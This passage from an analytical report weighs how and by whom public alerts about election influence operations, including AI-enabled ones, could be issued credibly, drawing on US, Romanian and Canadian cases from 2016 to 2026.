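Full Fact's levels cover honest mistakes as well as covert campaigns, so a high level isn't evidence of a covert campaign. The Breakout Scale can miss operations that aren't trying to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* gives the example of a commercial service that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, which used fake personas to promote its clients' political views. Anthropic thought such operations needed a new measure based on how well they build relationships and join communities. The Breakout Scale also has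 no category for a claim that reaches voters through a chatbot's answer.

An alert should give severity and probability separately, because a severity rating doesn't show how likely it is that an operation exists. A category five claim may turn out to have no operation behind it, and investigators may be certain about an operation in category one. Canada's panel considered both severity and probability but didn't publish a scale for either.

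### Faked view counts

Most estimates of severity start with view counts, which operators can fake. Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), reported that Matryoshka's operators did this before the midterms with "an army of bots". According to Meduza, the inflated posts attracted almost no likes or reposts.

Fake views can reverse the decision. If nine in ten views in the earlier example were fake, L would fall from 20 to 2. The threshold would then be 2 ÷ (0.25 × 2), or 400%, so even certainty would not justify an alert. An agency that relied on the view count could end up publicising a video that few people had watched.

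For now, the fakes can be recognised by how few likes and reposts they get, but operators can buy those as well. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia, tested commercial manipulation services on seven platforms and counted more than 30,000 fake accounts that delivered over 100,000 fake engagements. The platforms removed just over half of the accounts, the highest rate so far in that series of tests, but the services were still cheap and easy to find.

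Small view counts can be inflated too. In November 2024 DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024) found signs of fake amplification on election videos that hadn't yet reached 7,000 views. Even genuine totals need careful interpretation. News reports said that up to 126 million Facebook users could have seen the Internet Research Agency's posts, but Nimmo points out that this figure shows that the operation was big but doesn't establish that it had much effect.

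An agency should give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as a share by someone with a large real audience, or a real user copying the post to a platform where the operators have no accounts. Platforms could help most by giving the agency an estimate of how many real people in the affected area saw the post. Until then, the agency could publish a range or say that it doesn't know the number.

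### Keeping score

Weather forecasters find out whether their forecasts were right. *Decisions, decisions…!*, an article by Palmer and Richardson from the European weather centre ECMWF, describes someone who acts whenever the forecast probability of bad weather exceeds C ÷ L, the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. After a season, that person can work out how much the forecasts were worth, but only with a record of each day's weather.

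Nobody keeps an agreed record of that kind for influence operations. Public lists mostly show what platforms have removed. Google's *TAG Bulletin* for the last quarter of 2025, for example, reports that the company closed eight YouTube channels in a Russia-linked operation that criticised Moldova. An agency would also need to know which suspicious cases investigators examined and dismissed, and which operations they missed, but a list of removals doesn't show this. As Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out, detectors tested against such lists will look best at finding what platforms already know how to find.

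Harm is even harder to record. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that researchers can judge influence only by comparing how people behaved with how they would probably have behaved without the operation. Successful alerts make this harder because they reduce the harm that a later reviewer would look for. Nimmo notes that investigators usually find an operation when it is already running. As a result, they often don't know what people thought before it began.

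An agency could check its probabilities against outcomes, as a rain forecaster can, but collecting enough cases would take years. The reviewed detector in the earlier example produces only about 14 alerts a year. At that rate, an agency whose alerts are right 65% of the time in the long run could easily be right anywhere from 40% to 90% of the time in a single year, and the lower figure is at the threshold. Narrowing the margin of error to ten points either way would take about 87 alerts, or a little over six years.

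A warning agency would learn faster by recording a probability for every flag, including the ones it decided not to announce. The example has about 58 of these a year. Outside reviewers could return to each case 12 months later, when leaked files, court cases or platform data may have shown who was behind it. They should list unresolved cases separately, because an agency judging its own work would be tempted to count them as hits.

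## Who could issue alerts that people of all parties would believe?

Unlike a hurricane warning, an alert about an influence operation usually implies that somebody is secretly helping one candidate or hurting another, so readers have good reason to ask what the issuer stands to gain. Government leaders may be contesting the election themselves, and could gain by exposing foreign help for a rival or hiding foreign help for themselves. Tomz and Weeks found that voters judge interference largely by which party it helps. Suspicion of political motives also damaged the colour-coded terrorism alert.

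Suspicions of partisanship can slow down even an honest government. In 2016 Barack Obama's administration didn't publicly blame Russia for the theft of Democratic emails until 7 October, a month before the election. Officials held back partly because they feared they would seem to be campaigning for Hillary Clinton.

### From quick notices to silence in the United States

By 2024 American agencies had become much faster. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the spy agencies, and other federal bodies issued public statements "sometimes more than once a week" (Matishak, 2026, *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*). One fake video, which NPR lists among Storm-1516's earlier work, seemed to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots for Donald Trump. County officials rejected it on 24 October,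 the day it spread. The next day ODNI, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly attributed it to Russian actors.

A week later another video showed a supposed Haitian immigrant boasting that he had voted several times in Georgia. Brad Raffensperger, the state's Republican secretary of state, called it fake the day it appeared, and a day later federal agencies again identified who had made it. Local officials could say within hours that the videos were false because they know what their own ballots and voter rolls look like.

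But the notices came from an administration whose vice president, Kamala Harris, was on the ballot, and they were consistent with an intelligence judgement that Russia wanted her to lose. A Trump voter in October 2024 could not check that judgement, though a classified review completed in 2025 reached the same one, according to Matishak's sources.

In 2025 Trump's new administration closed or cut most of the offices behind this work.

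| Office | What happened in 2025 | Reason the administration gave |
|---|---|---|
| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February | To free staff for more pressing work and prevent political abuse of the justice system |
| CISA's election teams | The agency laid off election staff | CISA had strayed from its mission into policing speech |
| State Department's office on foreign information manipulation | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it in April | It had helped to silence and censor Americans |
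| ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center | Intelligence director Tulsi Gabbard announced its closure in August | It duplicated other work, and the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing speech |

The complaint about duplication is partly justified, since several agencies were tracking the same Russian operations. The complaint about censorship is mostly about officials' private dealings with social media companies. A public notice that a video is fake doesn't remove the video, so the government could have ended those dealings and kept the notices.

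The cuts also went well beyond work on speech. A centre that sent real-time threat alerts to election offices lost its federal funding, and CISA's election monitoring room did not operate for the November 2025 elections, according to Axios' *Election security cutbacks force local officials to go it alone* (2025). The Brennan Center (2026), a law institute that studies elections, called the cutbacks "a serious and ongoing threat" to the infrastructure that local officials depend on. Some of the concern came from Republicans such as Raffensperger, who mentioned Russia, Iran and AI when he discussed current threats with NOTUS. Its article *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled* also quotes state officials saying that CISA had stopped giving them election-focused support.

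Trust between the levels of government had fallen too. On a CISA call in August 2026, a state official asked why states should trust the agency "when your boss says that he wants to jail us", according to PBS's *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*. The official was referring to a recent threat to prosecute election officials who didn't cooperate with the administration.

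### Did any federal agency warn the public in 2026?

In September 2026, officials told congressional staff that AI tools had brought a wider range of foreign actors, including the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, into influence campaigns. They also said they would write two more classified reports before the election but would not release any more declassified findings or warnings to the public, as Matishak reported.

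Federal agencies did publish election notices in October:

- On 15 October the FBI issued three, about threats to election workers, election crimes and scams. The notice on crimes, FBI (2026), advises voters to verify who produced election information and to report lies about when or how to vote.
- The scams included cloned candidates' voices that criminals used to steal money and voter data, according to Markovic (2026), in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*.
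- On 16 October the FBI and CISA warned about AI-written phishing messages, according to EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026).

None of these was about an influence operation, whereas before the 2022 midterms the two agencies had issued a notice explaining how foreign actors spread false claims (summarised in CISA, 2022). No federal agency appears to have issued a public alert about a particular influence operation before the 2026 vote. The agencies could still name Russia when they chose to, as in March, when FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) blamed Russian intelligence for a phishing campaign that was still under way.

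The press and two politicians partly filled the gap. On 18 September the *New York Times* reported on classified assessments of new Russian operations, according to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026). On 20 October, the day the Talarico video appeared, senior members of Congress received another classified assessment. Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrats on the two intelligence committees, described it to reporters the next day.

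The lawmakers could say little about the briefing because its details were classified, so Warner cited news reports when he mentioned the AI fakes aimed at Talarico (Landay, 2026, *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*). The closest thing to official confirmation was therefore a senator repeating what journalists had learned from private researchers.

Who delivered the warning also affected what voters heard. The assessment found that Russia opposed candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine, according to NPR. But Warner said Russia was "going after Democrats", and several headlines repeated that. Republican voters heard two Democrats announce that Russia was against the Democrats, and many probably didn't hear that some Republicans might be targets too. A joint statement with the Republican committee chairs could have led with the finding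 about Ukraine.

Himes and Warner were at least as worried about false warnings from the government. *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026) reports that they had rehearsed what to do if Trump used an isolated or fabricated piece of intelligence to contest the result. If the president announced an Iranian operation at noon on election day, Himes planned to go on television and say that he had received no such information. NPR's *Top 2 Democrats on Intel say they're preparing for Trump to claim* (2026) also includes the White House's reply that Trump had done more than any other president to ensure free and fair elections.

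The lawmakers' fear had some basis. In a national address in June, Trump had accused China of illicitly acquiring 220 million voter files, which Matishak notes are publicly accessible in all 50 states. TechRadar's *FBI says US public should take extra care* reports that the FBI and CISA warned voters about this kind of claim in an earlier election, explaining that hackers present voter data anyone can legally buy as "proof" of a break-in. In October, the Democracy Defenders Fund (2026), an advocacy group, asked federal watchdogs to investigate an FBI video that it said attacked Democrats during early voting. This is one group's complaint, but the FBI will struggle to persuade Democrats with its next notice while it faces such an accusation.

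In July, Senate Democrats feared that Jay Clayton, then the nominee for intelligence director, would undermine election security (Burnett, 2026, *National Intelligence nominee Jay Clayton faces questions over potential election interference*). By October, Himes and Warner reported better access under him (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*). But better access for lawmakers did little for local officials. Two days before the election, CNN reported that the channels for telling them about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016 (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*).

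### Three warnings that damaged trust

Warnings about foreign influence have gone wrong in several ways, and not only when a government issued them.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund in Washington, launched a website called Hamilton 68 in August 2017. It displayed the topics that about 600 Twitter accounts were promoting and described the accounts as linked to Russian influence efforts, but it kept the list secret. News organisations used it for stories about Russian bots promoting American hashtags. Twitter employees worked out which accounts were on the list and found that many belonged to ordinary people in Western countries. They considered criticising the site publicly but decided not to, according to internal emails that the journalist Matt Taibbi published in 2023.

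The Alliance replied that it had always said some of the accounts belonged to real people who spread Russian themes without knowing it, and that reporters had misdescribed the site. It had a fair point about the reporters, but the dashboard combined state media, bots and sincere Americans, so nobody could use it to determine which of them was behind a hashtag. The list of accounts was also hidden, so nobody could correct it. The first people harmed were those whose opinions the coverage treated as Russian, many of them conservatives. The episode also gave critics of later, more careful research an easy example.

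The second case began on 14 October 2020, when the *New York Post* published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic presidential candidate. Five days later, 51 former intelligence officials signed a letter saying the story had "all the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation". They also admitted in the letter that they had no evidence of Russian involvement and didn't know whether the emails were genuine. *Politico*'s headline left that out, and Joe Biden cited the letter in a debate that week.

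News organisations later authenticated many of the emails, and prosecutors used the laptop as evidence at Hunter Biden's trial in 2024. No public evidence has shown that Russia was behind the story. Michael Morell, a former acting CIA director who organised the letter, told congressional investigators in 2023 that he had wanted to help Biden win. The signatories had no official role and no access to the evidence, but many voters will have taken the letter as the view of the intelligence services. The letter misled people about genuine material just before an election. Trump revoked the signatories' security clearances on his first day back in office.

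Romania's government acted on its warning, which greatly raised the stakes. Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024. On 4 December, President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence documents that described a coordinated TikTok campaign in Georgescu's favour and compared it to Russian methods. Two days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the vote after Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the second round.

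On 20 December the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced payment for part of the TikTok campaign to the National Liberal Party, a governing party that Iohannis had once led. The party said that it had ordered a general campaign about responsible voting and that somebody had diverted it to help Georgescu. The payment doesn't rule out Russian involvement elsewhere, which Romanian prosecutors have since alleged. But the state had cancelled more than nine million votes partly because of activity that a governing party had apparently funded. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts that advises European governments, said that a decision to annul an election shouldn't rest on classified intelligence alone.

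An alert would have been a much smaller step than an annulment, and voters would have had time to hear the correction. An alert that blamed foreign actors would still have been partly wrong, but a notice that "somebody is paying influencers to promote a candidate without saying so" would have been accurate no matter who was paying.

### Does an official alert threaten free speech?

Some Americans object to official alerts in principle, because a government that announces which political messages are suspect can go on to suppress them. Federal officials used to flag posts to social media companies, and Missouri and Louisiana sued over it in 2022. The Supreme Court ruled in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it never decided whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

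Private warnings also influenced the handling of the laptop story. Facebook limited its spread in 2020, and Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, later said that the FBI had warned the company to expect a Russian operation of that sort. He came to regret the decision. The case is a problem for the proposal that an agency should warn platforms and newsrooms on weaker evidence than it would need to warn the public. A private notice amplifies an operation less than a public one, but the people whose posts disappear because of it may never learn that it existed. An agency could reduce this danger by publishing its private notices a few months later.

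The reply to the objection is that a public alert adds speech and leaves the original message alone. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Meese v. Keene* (1987), when it allowed the government to classify three Canadian films as "political propaganda" under a law on foreign agents. Disclosure, it said, didn't stop anyone from showing or watching the films. Lisa Kaplan, who founded Alethea, told NPR that she had come to see Russia as "essentially a dark money PAC", a political group that hides its donors. Seen that way, an alert resembles the disclosure election law already requires of advertisers.

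This reply works best for alerts with a narrow scope. France's VIGINUM and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency cover only foreign activity. A stricter rule would require evidence of both a foreign actor and concealment before an alert could be issued, so an American who sincerely repeats a Russian claim could never be the subject of an alert. The rule could also bar the agency from asking for content to be removed and from naming private citizens who merely shared it.

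These limits exclude domestic operations, including any funded by the National Liberals in Romania, and leave them to electoral regulators and journalists. They also can't keep an agency entirely out of disputes about truth. An alert about the Talarico video that described only the accounts spreading it would leave out what voters most needed to know. The agency could report what the real former pupil said, as the invented notice did, and let readers draw the conclusion.

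### Whom do people believe?

Warnings still work on people who distrust the issuer, but less well. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans. Labels reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% on average and by about 13% among the people who trusted fact-checkers least. This matters because distrust of fact-checkers differs by party. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats.

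If an official alert worked the same way, it would still help sceptics, but only about half as much. This estimate may be too optimistic, because most of the headlines in the experiments mattered less to people than a scandal about their own candidate would.

Speakers who go against their own side's interest can be more convincing. In Carey's American experiment, quotes from Republican judges and officials did more than a prebunk to convince Republicans that Biden had won fairly. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2017) found that a Republican politician's denial was the most effective correction to the rumour that Obama's health law would create "death panels", and that it worked on Democrats as well.

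The best person to announce that a video of Talarico was fake would have been a prominent Texas Republican. The issuer of an alert can't depend on such people to speak up, since those with the most credibility are the ones who gain from saying nothing. But it can involve them beforehand, for instance by having one respected figure from each party review the evidence and sign every alert. If one refused, the issuer could publish the alert with the refusal and the reasons for it, so that neither party had a veto.

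### Comparing the possible issuers

| Issuer | Access to evidence | Speed | Independence | Likely trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | Best on foreign states, though much of it is secret | About a day in 2024, when leaders allowed it | Answers to the government | Depends on who is in power |
| Electoral body | Best on ballots and voting rules, weak on attribution | Hours | Varies, since many US election chiefs run as party candidates | High for voting facts, especially from officials who contradict their own side |
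| Independent research network | Public posts, with little platform or secret data | A day to several days | Depends on its funders | Readers can check the evidence, but few know the name |
| Panel with an eminent outsider | Whatever the agencies show it | Days | Better than officials alone | Depends on cross-party consent |
| Technology companies | Best on accounts, logins and AI prompts | Hours to act, often months to publish | Commercial and sometimes political interests | Outsiders can check little of the evidence |

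*The trust column is a judgement, because no experiment has compared all five.*

An electoral body is the obvious choice to issue alerts about a false voting date or a fake ballot video. It couldn't have done much about the Talarico accusation, which had nothing to do with how people vote. Private researchers were the main source of alerts in that case. Their independence from the government was a strength in 2026, but it leaves them exposed to legal and political pressure. Stanford University wound down much of its Internet Observatory in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional demands over its election research.

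Companies have evidence that nobody else can get, but their owners can also take sides in elections. Elon Musk, who owns X, spent more than $250 million supporting Trump and other Republicans in 2024. X helped by suspending the account behind the Talarico video, but a suspension doesn't tell viewers why a video has disappeared.

These weaknesses differ, so a combination should work better than any single issuer. Researchers could immediately publish what the public evidence supports, and companies could give them the account data to test it. Intelligence agencies could confirm or dispute the attribution when they know more. If a research group, a company and an agency each examined the evidence separately and agreed, their conclusion would be hard to dismiss as a partisan trick. Twitter's staff could have provided such a check on Hamilton 68 by publishing what they knew.

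### Why Canada's panel got no outsider

Canada's weekly briefings came from civil servants. In her final report in January 2025, before that year's election, Marie-Josée Hogue had noted that the public hardly knew the panel's members and that not everyone understands that public servants are non-partisan. She proposed adding a distinguished Canadian who had the public's confidence and could represent the panel publicly if it had to make an announcement. To make the choice legitimate, the government would first consult the parties in the House of Commons and the senators.

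Hogue didn't expect this to happen before the election, but the panel tried anyway. On 5 March 2025, 18 days before the campaign began, the Clerk wrote to the parties and to leaders in the Senate to propose an appointment. According to the Government of Canada, every recipient had to agree, and not all of them did. It doesn't name those who didn't agree or give their reasons.

Requiring unanimity gave each recipient a veto when the parties trusted one another least. Even if they had all agreed, the timing would have been a problem, because a newcomer would have missed nearly all of the 17 preparatory meetings the panel had held since January 2024.

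Appointing an eminent person does not guarantee trust either. In March 2023 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau appointed David Johnston, a former governor general, to examine foreign interference. Opposition parties objected to Johnston's ties to the Trudeau family, the House of Commons voted for him to step aside, and he resigned in June. Trudeau had chosen him without the opposition's consent, a mistake that Hogue's consultation was meant to avoid.

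A future government could appoint the outsider soon after an election, when nobody knows which party the next alert will embarrass. It could require consent from the governing party, the largest opposition party and a majority of the other parties, so that one small party couldn't block the appointment. The outsider would also need access to the underlying intelligence and the power to publish a dissent. Otherwise viewers would see a more familiar face on the panel but would still be relying on the government's word.
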